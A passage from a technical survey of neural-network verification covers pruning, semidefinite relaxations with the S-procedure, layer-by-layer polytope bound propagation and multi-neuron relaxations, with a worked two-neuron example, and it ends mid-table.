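Pruning narrows the bounds most in deep networks, where interval bounds are loosest. In a network with 20 layers of about 100 neurons, the average bound width before pruning was around 10¹⁰. Removing 60% of the neurons, after training with a penalty that drives whole neurons towards zero, reduced the width by up to ten orders of magnitude. Across more than 1,000 networks, pruning shortened the solving time by a factor of ten to ten thousand, with some loss of accuracy. Lastrucci and colleagues used interval bounds throughout, so they did not measure how much LP tightening would add after pruning. They argue that pruning gives some of the same benefit as LP tightening with almost no extra computation.

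Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, combine the two steps. They begin with interval or LP bounds and delete every neuron proved inactive. Next they take the neurons that are off for at least 90% of sampled inputs, shift their biases just far enough to switch them off on the whole sample, and delete them too. They then merge neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional, recompute the bounds, and finally shift the biases of neurons that are almost always on. On a design problem for an aviation fuel plant with three embedded networks, this reduced computing time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference.

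An error of 1% may be acceptable to a plant designer, but a proof about a network with that error may not hold for the original. Removing provably inactive neurons is harmless, but ordinary pruning, or removing neurons that are merely inactive on a sample, can change the network's function on the input region. Applying the proof to the original then requires a proven bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs over the whole region, and finding that bound is another verification problem. The simplest solution is to prune before deployment, then verify and deploy the pruned network. If the original has to stay in use, the pruned copy can still help to find counterexamples, a use that Lastrucci and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Pham and colleagues. Running the original once on any input that violates the property in the copy shows whether it is a real counterexample.

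## Propagating a polytope layer by layer with semidefinite programs

Quadratic inequalities are a compromise between LP bounds, which are loose, and MILP bounds, which can take exponential time. Khalife and colleagues use these inequalities to enclose each hidden layer's values in a polytope, and use that polytope to compute bounds on the next layer. Their method needs an SDP solver and an LP solver but no binary variables.

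### A ReLU as three inequalities

A pre-activation z and a post-activation a satisfy a = ReLU(z) exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(z − a) ≥ 0.

The first two inequalities give a ≥ 0 and z − a ≤ 0, so a(z − a) ≤ 0. The third gives a(z − a) ≥ 0, so the product is zero and either a = 0 or a = z. If a = 0, the second inequality gives z ≤ 0, and if a = z, the first gives z ≥ 0. The three inequalities therefore hold only when a = ReLU(z).

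Unlike the triangle and big-M constraints, this description does not contain the bounds l and u. It is exact for every z but not convex, and replacing it with an SDP introduces looseness. The hidden-layer bounds help limit that looseness when they are added as further quadratic inequalities. If z lies in [l, u], then (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0, because both factors are nonnegative. The same kind of inequality describes the range [l′, u′] of a post-activation or [l₀, u₀] of an input. For the inputs of the two-neuron example, it is 1 − x² ≥ 0.

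Every constraint in the method is therefore a product of two affine functions of the network's values. Linear inequalities fit this form if the second factor is the constant 1.

| Constraint | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Input within its range | x − l₀ | u₀ − x |
| Post-activation nonnegative | a | 1 |
| Post-activation at least the pre-activation | a − z | 1 |
| Post-activation equal to 0 or z | a | z − a |
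| Pre-activation within its bounds | z − l | u − z |
| Post-activation within its bounds | a − l′ | u′ − a |

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, note that one product per input already describes a box exactly. One could add many more, such as products of the bounds on two different inputs, but these did not tighten the results in their computations.

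### Combining the constraints in one matrix inequality

To bound layer k, stack the values that the network computes up to that layer in one long vector,

ξ = (x, a⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᵏ⁾, 1).

The pre-activations need no entries of their own, since each is an affine function of the layer before. The final 1 turns every affine function of these values into a dot product gᵀξ, with the constant term as the last entry of g. A constraint with factors gᵀξ and hᵀξ then becomes

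ξᵀMξ ≥ 0, where M = ½(ghᵀ + hgᵀ).

M is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights, the biases and the current bounds. Each row of the table above gives one such matrix for every neuron or input it applies to. We number these matrices M₁, M₂, and so on.

Now fix a vector c and look for a number d such that cᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ d for every input in the region. Let T(d) be the matrix built in the same way from the factors cᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ − d and 1. The SDP is to minimize d subject to

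λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + … + T(d) ⪯ 0, with every λᵣ ≥ 0.

The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on its left has no positive eigenvalue or, equivalently, that multiplying the matrix on both sides by the same vector never gives a positive number. The unknowns are d and the multipliers λᵣ. The matrix depends linearly on them, so the problem is an SDP.

The proof that a feasible solution gives a valid bound takes a few lines. Choose any input in the region, run the network on it and collect the values in ξ. Multiplying the matrix inequality by ξ on both sides gives

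λ₁ξᵀM₁ξ + λ₂ξᵀM₂ξ + … + cᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ − d ≤ 0.

Every term before cᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ is a nonnegative multiplier times a nonnegative number, so cᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ − d cannot be positive and the bound holds for every input.

Control engineers call this argument the S-procedure. It resembles the Lagrange-multiplier argument of Dvijotham and colleagues, but it allows products of the network's values as well as linear terms. As in that argument, the multipliers need not be the best ones, so a solver that stops early still gives a sound bound if its multipliers satisfy the matrix inequality. Rounding errors can make it hard to confirm that they do.

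A bound can be true even if it has no feasible multipliers, because the matrix inequality has to hold for every vector of the right length, including vectors that no run of the network produces. The smallest d that has feasible multipliers is therefore usually above the true maximum.

The multiplier of a(z − a) can safely take either sign because a(z − a) is zero on any real run, and Fazlyab and colleagues allow this. They also allow negative multipliers for a − z when a neuron is stably active, since then a = z, and for a when it is stably inactive, since then a = 0. Khalife and colleagues instead remove the stable neurons, which also makes the matrix smaller.

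### The two-neuron example by hand

For the two-neuron example the vector ξ is (x₁, x₂, a₁, a₂, 1), so the matrices are only five by five, and it is possible to solve the SDP on paper. The ReLU constraints give

a₁² = a₁(x₁ + x₂) and a₂² = a₂(x₁ − x₂).

Define p = a₁ + a₂ − x₁ and q = a₁ − a₂ − x₂. Expanding the squares gives

p² + q² = 2(a₁² + a₂²) − 2x₁(a₁ + a₂) − 2x₂(a₁ − a₂) + x₁² + x₂².

By the two ReLU equations, the first three terms on the right add up to zero. This leaves p² + q² = x₁² + x₂², which is at most 2 because each input lies in [−1, 1]. Therefore p ≤ √2, and

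a₁ + a₂ = x₁ + p ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

The corresponding multipliers are √2/2 for each a(z − a), (2 + √2)/4 for 1 − x₁² and √2/4 for 1 − x₂². All the others are zero. With these numbers, the S-procedure amounts to the identity

1 + √2 − (a₁ + a₂) = (√2/2)[a₁(z₁ − a₁) + a₂(z₂ − a₂)] + ((2 + √2)/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²) + ½(1 − x₁)² + (√2/4)(p − √2)² + (√2/4)q².

Expanding both sides confirms the identity. The terms on the right are nonnegative on every run of the network, so the left-hand side is too. The three squares at the end come from the matrix inequality, because a quadratic expression that is never negative is always a sum of squares.

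The example comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, who used the same two neurons, with inputs between −ε and ε, to show that an SDP can give a better bound than an LP. Their formulation collects the pairwise products of the network's values in a matrix P = ξξᵀ instead of using multipliers. The quadratic constraints then become linear in the entries of P. On a real run of the network, P has rank one, but requiring this is not a convex constraint, so they replace it with the weaker requirement that P have no negative eigenvalue.

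Any matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of dot products between some set of vectors, so the relaxed problem represents each quantity in the network as a vector. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector e, and the value of any other quantity is the dot product of its vector with e. In a real run of the network, all the vectors are parallel to e, but the relaxation also allows them to point in other directions.

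This picture explains why the SDP does better than the triangles. Since a(z − a) = 0, the vectors for a and z − a are perpendicular, so the vector for a lies on a sphere that has the vector for z as its diameter. The largest value that a can take is therefore half the value of z plus half the length of its vector. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations have the value 1. Each triangle allows a post-activation of 1.5 there, which would require the pre-activation's vector to have length 2. But z₁ and z₂ are the sum and the difference of the vectors for x₁ and x₂, whose lengths are at most 1. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of z₁ and z₂ add up to at most 4, so the two vectors cannot both have length 2. The largest length both can have is √2, which gives each post-activation a value of (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207.

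A feasible solution of the SDP attains this compromise, so no choice of multipliers can prove a bound below 1 + √2. Let the vector for x₁ be e and the vector for x₂ be a unit vector perpendicular to e. Then the value of x₂ is 0 and the value of x₂² is 1. No single input could produce both values, but they satisfy every constraint in the SDP. The triangles and the bounds [−2, 2] on the pre-activations and [0, 2] on the post-activations do not exclude this solution.

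For a single ReLU, the triangle can be tighter than the quadratic constraints, as Raghunathan and colleagues point out. Take a neuron with bounds l = −0.5 and u = 2. At z = 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.4, while the quadratic constraints allow 0.5. An implementer can get the advantages of both by adding the upper side of each triangle as a linear constraint, since the S-procedure accepts any valid inequality.

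The SDP's advantage can grow with the number of neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse one layer of m ReLUs with n inputs between −1 and 1, where every weight is randomly 1 or −1, and bound the sum of the outputs. The LP bound is at least mn/2, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√n + n√m. When m = n, the LP bound is therefore looser by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √n. Random weights make the proof easier, but trained networks may behave differently.

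### From output bounds to hidden-layer bounds

If the formulations of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Fazlyab and colleagues contain the same constraints, each is the dual of the other, and the multipliers λᵣ are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints on P. But if a solver stops early, only the multipliers give a safe upper bound, because a suboptimal P gives a value below the SDP's maximum. Fazlyab and colleagues also add constraints that link pairs of neurons, which makes their bounds tighter in deep networks.

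Their version extends to other activation functions without changing the matrix inequality, given suitable quadratic inequalities for each function. For tanh, two generic ones are a(z − a) ≥ 0 and 1 − a² ≥ 0, but they bound the curve loosely. To get tighter ones for a given range of z, Khalife and colleagues first fit candidate inequalities to sample points on and off the curve. The fit doesn't guarantee that the candidates hold between the sample points, so they then approximate tanh by polynomials with known error bounds and check each candidate with a sum-of-squares proof. For z between −20 and 20, this gives eight verified inequalities, which they use together with 1 − a² ≥ 0.

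Fazlyab and colleagues already used the SDP to enclose a network's outputs in a polytope with fixed facet directions. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) applied this method repeatedly to a linear system with a neural controller, such as a quadrotor. Each round of SDPs gives a polytope that contains every state the system can reach after one time step, and the next round uses that polytope as its set of initial states.

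Raghunathan and colleagues bounded the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic, as did Fazlyab and colleagues in their experiments. None of this early work used SDPs to compute these bounds. Raghunathan and colleagues report that without the constraints containing the bounds, the SDP left more than 90% of test images uncertified. In the geometric picture, these constraints limit the lengths of the vectors, and long vectors allow a post-activation to exceed its true value. Raghunathan and colleagues suggested that tighter hidden-layer bounds could improve the results further. Khalife and colleagues obtain such bounds from the SDP itself by stopping at each hidden layer in turn and treating it as the output.

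### The loop over layers

The whole procedure for a ReLU network is as follows.

1. Run IBP through the network to get an interval for every pre-activation and post-activation. Set k = 1.
2. Remove the neurons in layer k that the current intervals prove stable.
3. Choose facet directions c₁, …, cₘ for the post-activations of layer k. For each direction cⱼ, solve the SDP for the smallest offset dⱼ.
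4. Form the polytope of all vectors a⁽ᵏ⁾ that satisfy cⱼᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ dⱼ for every j.
5. For each neuron in layer k + 1, solve two LPs that minimize and maximize its pre-activation over this polytope.
6. Intersect the resulting interval with the one from IBP by keeping the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. Increase k by 1 and return to step 2.

After the last hidden layer, the verifier bounds the output with one more SDP for each quantity of interest. To check only whether the output satisfies cᵀy ≤ d for a given d, it can fix d and look for any feasible multipliers. Khalife and colleagues include constraints that couple several ReLUs in these final SDPs but omit them from the hidden-layer SDPs, where the extra time is typically not worth it.

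The first step can use methods other than IBP. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) compute the starting bounds for their SDPs with alpha-CROWN and use them to delete inactive neurons.

Removing stable neurons is simple if the program stores two coefficient vectors for each neuron, s for its pre-activation and r for its post-activation, so that z = sᵀξ and a = rᵀξ. To get s for a neuron in the next layer, the program takes the weighted sum of the current layer's r vectors and adds the bias to the last entry. The vector r is zero for an inactive neuron and equals s for an active one, while for an unstable neuron it has a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. Only the inputs and the unstable neurons then need a place in ξ, and the program can build every matrix in the SDP from these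 vectors.

In step 3, the SDP for layer k covers the network from the input up to that layer. Its matrix has one row for each input, one for each unstable neuron up to layer k, and one for the constant. For a network with five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, all unstable, the matrix has 56 rows at the first layer and 156 at the third. Later SDPs therefore take much longer to solve than early ones. Khalife and colleagues solve the SDPs within each layer in parallel.

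The polytope needs at least two facets per neuron, one for the largest and one for the smallest value of its post-activation. These make the polytope bounded, so every LP in step 5 has a finite optimum. In layer k itself, an upper bound on a post-activation a is also an upper bound on the pre-activation z, since z ≤ a for every ReLU, and it may be tighter than the one the layer started with.

In exact arithmetic, the intersection in step 6 is often unnecessary. If the SDPs contain the interval bounds on the post-activations as constraints, they can always prove those same bounds again. With l′ = 0, for instance, the identity

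u′ − a = (1/u′)a(u′ − a) + (1/u′)(u′ − a)²

is already a proof by the S-procedure that a ≤ u′. The polytope then fits inside the box that IBP would use, and the LPs cannot give wider intervals than IBP. The intersection takes no time, however, and it protects against inaccurate solutions and against polytopes with missing facets. It also makes sense to rerun IBP from layer k + 1 onwards with the new intervals, so that the bounds on all later layers benefit immediately.

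In the two-neuron example, all three neurons start out unstable under the IBP bounds. Suppose that the facet directions for the first layer are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The five SDPs return the offsets 2, 0, 2, 0 and 1 + √2, which describe the polytope

0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2, 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 2, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.414.

The polytope's area is about 2.74, compared with 4 for the square from IBP and 2 for the set of pairs that the network can produce. With z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5, the two LPs return −2.5 and about −0.086. Intersecting these bounds with the IBP interval gives z₃ the range [−2.5, −0.086], so the third neuron is inactive. The verifier removes it, which makes the output 0.4 − a₃ the constant 0.4 and settles the query without branching.

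The margin is small. If the third neuron's bias were −2.4 instead of −2.5, its upper bound would be about 0.014 and it would still count as unstable, although its true maximum would be −0.4. The result also depends on the fifth direction, because with the first four alone the polytope is the IBP square and the LP returns the IBP bound of 1.5. The SDP relaxation links the two neurons, but that link affects the next layer only if a facet of the polytope constrains them jointly.

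### What the polytope leaves out

The polytope contains no information about the inputs or the earlier layers. This omission does not by itself loosen the bounds, because the next layer depends on the earlier ones only through the post-activations a⁽ᵏ⁾. If the polytope matched the set of reachable post-activations exactly, the LPs would return the exact range of every pre-activation in layer k + 1. In practice the polytope is larger than this set because the set is often not convex, the SDP offsets are usually somewhat too large, and the polytope has facets in only a few of the infinitely many directions.

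The last of these can loosen the bounds on neurons in layer k + 1. For a neuron with weight vector w, the verifier could instead solve an SDP with c = w, and the result would never be worse than the LP bound from the polytope. By linear programming duality, the LP bound is a weighted sum of the offsets dⱼ, with nonnegative weights for which the same weighted sum of the directions cⱼ equals w. Each offset has multipliers that satisfy a matrix inequality. Adding these inequalities with the same weights gives a feasible solution to the SDP for w, with the LP bound as its offset. Since the SDP finds the smallest feasible offset, its bound is at most the LP bound.

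The difference can be large enough to matter. Suppose we need an upper bound on 2a₁ + a₂ for another neuron in the second layer of the example. IBP gives 6 and the triangles give 5. The LP over the polytope gives about 4.41, at the corner where a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.414. An SDP in the direction (2, 1) gives about 4.14, and the true maximum is 4.

The polytope is worth computing when the next layer is wide, because the verifier can use the same facets for every neuron in that layer. If layer k has 50 neurons and layer k + 1 has 500, a polytope with 100 facets takes 100 SDPs and 1,000 LPs, while direct bounds take 1,000 SDPs. But if both layers have 50 neurons, even the smallest permissible polytope takes 100 SDPs, as many as the direct method, and its bounds are no tighter. Additional facets must then tighten the bounds on many neurons to justify their computing time.

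More information is lost after step 6. The LP bounds form a box around the pre-activations of layer k + 1, and this box, rather than the polytope, tightens the constraints in the next SDPs.

One might want to keep the facets by adding each inequality cⱼᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾ ≤ dⱼ to the later SDPs. By itself this changes nothing. The later SDPs already contain the constraints that proved the facet, or tighter versions of them, so any proof that uses the facet could use those constraints instead. Products of two facets are different. The expression

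(dᵢ − cᵢᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾)(dⱼ − cⱼᵀa⁽ᵏ⁾)

is nonnegative on every run, and an SDP cannot in general derive this from the two linear inequalities. Fazlyab and colleagues use exactly these products when the input set is a polytope. The bounds on a single neuron work in the same way, since (a − l′)(u′ − a) is the product of two opposite facets, which is why tighter intervals do improve the later SDPs. A polytope with m facets has m(m − 1)/2 such pairs, however, and each adds a multiplier to the problem.

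A verifier could also start every SDP from the last polytope instead of from the input, as Hu and colleagues do for successive time steps. Each SDP's matrix then covers only one layer, so it does not grow with depth. But any point that the polytope wrongly includes is carried into the next layer, and later SDPs cannot exclude it because they no longer contain the input constraints. This may be the only practical option for a controller that runs for many time steps, but for a network with a handful of hidden layers, the larger SDPs retain more information.

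Enclosures other than polytopes lose precision in different ways. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an SDP to derive a linear bound that accounts for the combined size of all the neurons in a layer, and build it into linear bound propagation with one extra parameter per layer. The method encloses each layer in an axis-aligned ellipsoid and works best when the inputs vary within a ball instead of a box. A weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, so the method has to fit a new axis-aligned one around it. In their later paper on affine images, Chiu and colleagues calculate that, in the direction where the tilted ellipsoid is narrowest, the new one is wider by a factor equal to the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the suitably rescaled weight matrix, which has no upper limit. They avoid this widening by keeping the tilted set and representing it as the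 weight matrix applied to the previous layer's enclosure.

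## Choosing the polytope's facets and the neurons to treat jointly

The loop over layers solves one SDP per facet direction, so the choice of directions affects the loop's running time and which dependences between neurons are passed to the next layer. A verifier can also capture dependences by adding constraints on several ReLUs at once, either in the SDPs or in an ordinary LP.

### Coordinates, singular vectors and pairs

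Khalife and colleagues start with the minimum set of directions required. For a layer of n neurons, these are the 2n coordinate directions eᵢ and −eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. These directions alone describe only a box, so the bound on a₁ + a₂ in the two-neuron example goes back to 4.

The next directions to add are the leading right-singular vectors of the next layer's weight matrix W. In the singular value decomposition, W is a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. If the post-activations move a distance t along vᵢ, the next pre-activations move a distance σᵢt. The next layer therefore amplifies looseness most along the vᵢ with the largest σᵢ. In the example, the next layer has the single weight row (1, 1), so its only right-singular vector with a nonzero σᵢ points along (1, 1). One facet in that direction keeps the bound at about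 2.41.

When the next layer has more than one neuron, the singular vectors are a compromise between the neurons' weight vectors. Suppose the next layer also has the neuron with weights (2, 1) from the previous section. The leading singular vector of the two rows points along (1, 0.62), and the SDP for that direction gives an offset of about 2.11. The table compares the resulting LP bounds with those from other facets.

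| Facets added to the coordinate facets | Bound on a₁ + a₂ | Bound on 2a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2.41 | 4.41 |
| (1, 0.62), the leading singular vector | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| None, but a separate SDP for each weight row | 2.41 | 4.14 |
| True maximum | 2 | 4 |

The singular vector improves both bounds greatly, but 2.88 is too loose to prove that the third neuron, whose bias is −2.5, is inactive. Adding the other singular vector, with either sign, does not change this. If a particular neuron needs to be proved stable and its bound is already close to zero, its own weight row is a better facet. It makes sense to leave out the rows of neurons that IBP has already proved inactive before computing the singular vectors, since tighter bounds on those neurons don't help.

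The largest family consists of all the directions ±eᵢ ± eⱼ. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of neurons with four sign patterns each, so there are 2n(n − 1) directions. For 50 neurons this is 4,900, or 49 times the number of coordinate directions. A facet aᵢ + aⱼ ≤ d can express that two neurons are never both large, and a facet −aᵢ − aⱼ ≤ −d that they are never both small. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) is at least 1 for every x, although each term can be zero. Many pair facets are redundant. In the two-neuron example, the coordinate facets already imply three of the four.

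Pairwise facets can also leave loose bounds in wide layers. Suppose that n neurons each range over [0, u] and that the next neuron adds them up. Any valid facet aᵢ + aⱼ ≤ d has d ≥ u, because one neuron alone can reach u. The point where every post-activation equals u/2 therefore satisfies all of these facets, so they cannot bring the bound on the sum below nu/2, even if only one neuron can be on at a time and the true maximum is u. In that case, a single facet along (1, 1, …, 1) can give the exact bound u. Dense directions, such as singular vectors, can therefore tighten bounds that stay loose however many pairs are used.

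On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer, Khalife and colleagues use the coordinate directions and 25 singular vectors. Using both signs of each direction requires at most 150 SDPs per layer, and fewer once stable neurons are removed. They report that adding pairs tightens the deepest layers much further but takes more computation. A verifier can begin with the coordinate directions and add facets only while they still improve the next layer's bounds.

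### Coupling ReLUs inside the SDP

A facet makes a dependence available to the next layer, but its offset is only as tight as the SDP that computes it. The SDPs described so far have separate constraints for each ReLU. To couple two of them, let pᵢ = aᵢ − zᵢ, the amount by which a post-activation exceeds its pre-activation. For a ReLU this is max(0, −zᵢ), so aᵢ and pᵢ are both nonnegative and at least one of them is zero. For any two neurons i and j, all four of these products are nonnegative:

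aᵢaⱼ ≥ 0, aᵢpⱼ ≥ 0, pᵢaⱼ ≥ 0 and pᵢpⱼ ≥ 0.

These look too obvious to be useful, but the SDP relaxation can violate them. Two of its vectors can both have positive values and still have a negative dot product. In the two-neuron example, the relaxed solution that reaches 1 + √2 has p₁p₂ ≈ −0.21. The constraint p₁p₂ ≥ 0 excludes it, and the improvement is easy to calculate. Since a₁p₁ = a₂p₂ = 0, every run of the network satisfies

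3(a₁ + a₂)² + 12p₁p₂ + (a₁ − a₂ + 2p₁ − 2p₂)² = 12x₁² + 4x₂².

The right-hand side is at most 16, and the last two terms on the left are nonnegative, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 4/√3 ≈ 2.31. Coupling lowers the SDP bound from 2.41 to 2.31 and the upper bound on the third neuron's pre-activation from about −0.09 to −0.19.

The choice of products matters. Fazlyab and colleagues couple neurons by using the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, which gives

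(aᵢ − aⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ − aᵢ + aⱼ) ≥ 0.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) shows that this constraint amounts to aᵢpⱼ ≥ 0 and pᵢaⱼ ≥ 0. The relaxed solution at 1 + √2 already satisfies both, so this kind of coupling would leave the bound in the example at 2.41.

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic constraint without constant or linear terms that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. The description has one condition for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns of the pre-activations. Each condition requires a matrix M to be copositive, which means that xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries. Checking copositivity is computationally hard, so the paper uses a stricter condition that an SDP can handle, which requires M to be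 the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries. The number of conditions still doubles with every added neuron, which restricts the complete set to small n.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore also give a smaller set with a single copositivity condition, built from aᵢpᵢ = 0 and products of the nonnegative quantities aᵢ and pᵢ. The slope constraints add nothing to this set. It is weaker than the complete set, which proves a better bound in their example with four ReLUs in a feedback loop.

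Khalife and colleagues use the smaller set, divide the unstable neurons into blocks, and form products only between neurons in the same block. A block of s neurons has 2s(s − 1) useful products. In a network with six layers of 50 unstable neurons each, coupling every pair would give 179,400 products, while blocks of ten, the size they use on ACAS Xu, give 5,400. They form the blocks either by taking neurons in order, in which case a block can span two layers, or by grouping neurons in the same layer whose incoming weight vectors have high cosine similarity.

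The similarity rule can miss useful pairs, although similar weights are a plausible sign of dependence. In the two-neuron example, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero. In a larger layer, the rule would rank this pair behind any pair with positive similarity, even though treating its neurons jointly tightens the bound.

An implementation can also be simpler than the published formula. Khalife and colleagues give each block a matrix that is the sum of two others, one with no negative eigenvalues and one with no negative entries. The first contributes a nonnegative amount for every vector, including vectors that no run of the network produces. Removing it from a feasible solution leaves the solution feasible, so the matrix with nonnegative entries is enough.

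Khalife and colleagues use the blocks only for the final output bounds, because coupling in the hidden layers would slow down the SDP for every facet and typically gain too little. This is plausible, because a network has few outputs but may need more than a hundred facets in each hidden layer. In the two-neuron example, adding the facet along (1, 1) lowers the bound from 4 to 2.41, and coupling then lowers it by only another 4%. But they report no test of coupled SDPs in the hidden layers. Their comparisons on ACAS Xu add coupling first and then polytope propagation, and measure only the output bounds. Since errors in early layers spread to later ones, coupling might be worth the extra computation in the first one or two layers, where the SDPs are smallest.

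### Joint constraints in a linear program

Multi-neuron relaxations capture the same kind of dependence without an SDP. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which relaxes groups of k neurons together. It groups the neurons with the largest triangles together, since they have the most looseness to remove. For each group, it uses a fast method such as DeepPoly to bound every nonzero combination of the pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities. For two neurons, these are again the four coordinate and four pair directions, but applied before the ReLU instead of after it. k-ReLU then splits the resulting polytope into 2ᵏ parts according to which neurons are on. The ReLUs are linear in each part, and the smallest convex set containing all the parts gives the joint constraints.

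Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with the same two neurons as the running example. The bounds on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ describe the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. For a ReLU, 2a − z = |z|, so the diamond is equivalent to

2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

This inequality is linear in the neurons' values, so an LP can use it. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, it gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. The bound of 2 is exact and tighter than either SDP bound.

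On a deep MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, the box around the ten outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. These volumes exaggerate the gain because they multiply ten widths together, but the improvement is still large. A typical output's interval became about five times narrower with pairs and eight times narrower with triples. According to *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), k-ReLU certified 506 input regions in one test, compared with 316 for a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately.

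Computing the convex sets exactly takes a long time, so k-ReLU can use only a few groups, most of which share no neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) approximates these sets in polynomial time, which allows many overlapping groups of three or four neurons. It also covers functions such as tanh. On a network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, PRIMA verified 612 of the 950 images that the network classified correctly, compared with 506 for k-ReLU, and took slightly less time per image. Müller and colleagues note that adding more or larger groups eventually makes the final LP too hard to solve, even when the constraints are quick to compute. PRIMA therefore tries separate relaxations first and adds joint constraints only if these fail.

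Relaxing one ReLU at a time can also capture some dependence. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) relax each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so the inequalities involve the individual inputs and not only their sum. In the two-neuron example this gives a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which add up to a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, again the exact bound. A neuron can have exponentially many of these inequalities, but they can find the most violated one in linear time and add inequalities only when the LP solution violates them. However, the relaxation lets each neuron's inputs range independently over a box, so it misses dependence that arose in earlier layers. On the network with eight layers of 200 neurons, it verified 528 images and took almost nine times as long as PRIMA.

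Relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly are still inexact for some ReLU networks, as *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves.

### Joint constraints for two or three neurons

If joint constraints for a whole network take too long to compute, a verifier can compute them for just a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) does this in Marabou, a complete verifier that normally gets its bounds from DeepPoly. The procedure runs once, before the search starts branching, for up to ten rounds. Each round chooses two or three neurons, computes joint constraints for them and tightens the bounds of the whole network.

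To choose the neurons, Shmuel and Katz adapt a branching heuristic, a rule that branch-and-bound verifiers use to pick the next neuron to split. Splitting a neuron is useful when its relaxation makes the output bounds loose, and Shmuel and Katz argue that such neurons are also good candidates for joint constraints. For each phase of an unstable neuron (on or off for a ReLU), they bound the network's output with linear expressions that hold in that phase. The neuron's score measures how wide a range these expressions, combined over all phases, leave for the output. They then select the layer with the highest total score and take its two or three highest-scoring neurons.

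The joint constraints bound sums and differences of the form ε₁(a₁ − s₁z₁) + ε₂(a₂ − s₂z₂), where each ε is −1, 0 or 1 and each s is the slope of one of the neuron's two bounding lines. At least two of the ε values must be nonzero, since the separate relaxations already cover the other cases. This leaves 4 combinations of ε values for two neurons and 20 for three, and would leave 72 for four. Each combination gives two inequalities, one using the slopes of the upper lines and one using the slopes of the lower lines.

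The procedure then finds the smallest right-hand side it can prove for each inequality. It starts with a Lagrange-multiplier bound and improves it with gradient steps. Next, for each combination of the chosen neurons' phases, it replaces those neurons' relaxations with their exact formulas and computes a new bound. One of the combinations must hold on any run, so the largest of these bounds is valid for all runs. Each inequality can then help tighten later ones.

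In the two-neuron example, both upper lines have slope 1/2, so for ε = (1, 1) the expression is a₁ − z₁/2 + a₂ − z₂/2. The separate triangles bound it by 2. It equals x₁ if both neurons are on, x₂ if only the first is on, −x₂ if only the second is on, and −x₁ if both are off. All four values are at most 1, so the procedure lowers the bound from 2 to 1. This gives the same exact constraint as k-ReLU without computing a convex hull.

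After adding the joint constraints, the procedure solves LPs to compute the neurons' bounds in a forward and a backward pass through the network. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the bounds stop changing or prove the property. Marabou then begins its search and uses DeepPoly for all later bounds, because repeating the joint computation at every branch would take too long.

Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries for six MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. They compared it with ordinary Marabou and with a version that computes joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons, grouping neighbouring ones in every layer. The three versions differ only in their initial bounds. Most of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The table shows how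 many queries each version settled, by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Network | Queries | Separate relaxations | Joint for a few neurons | Joint for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
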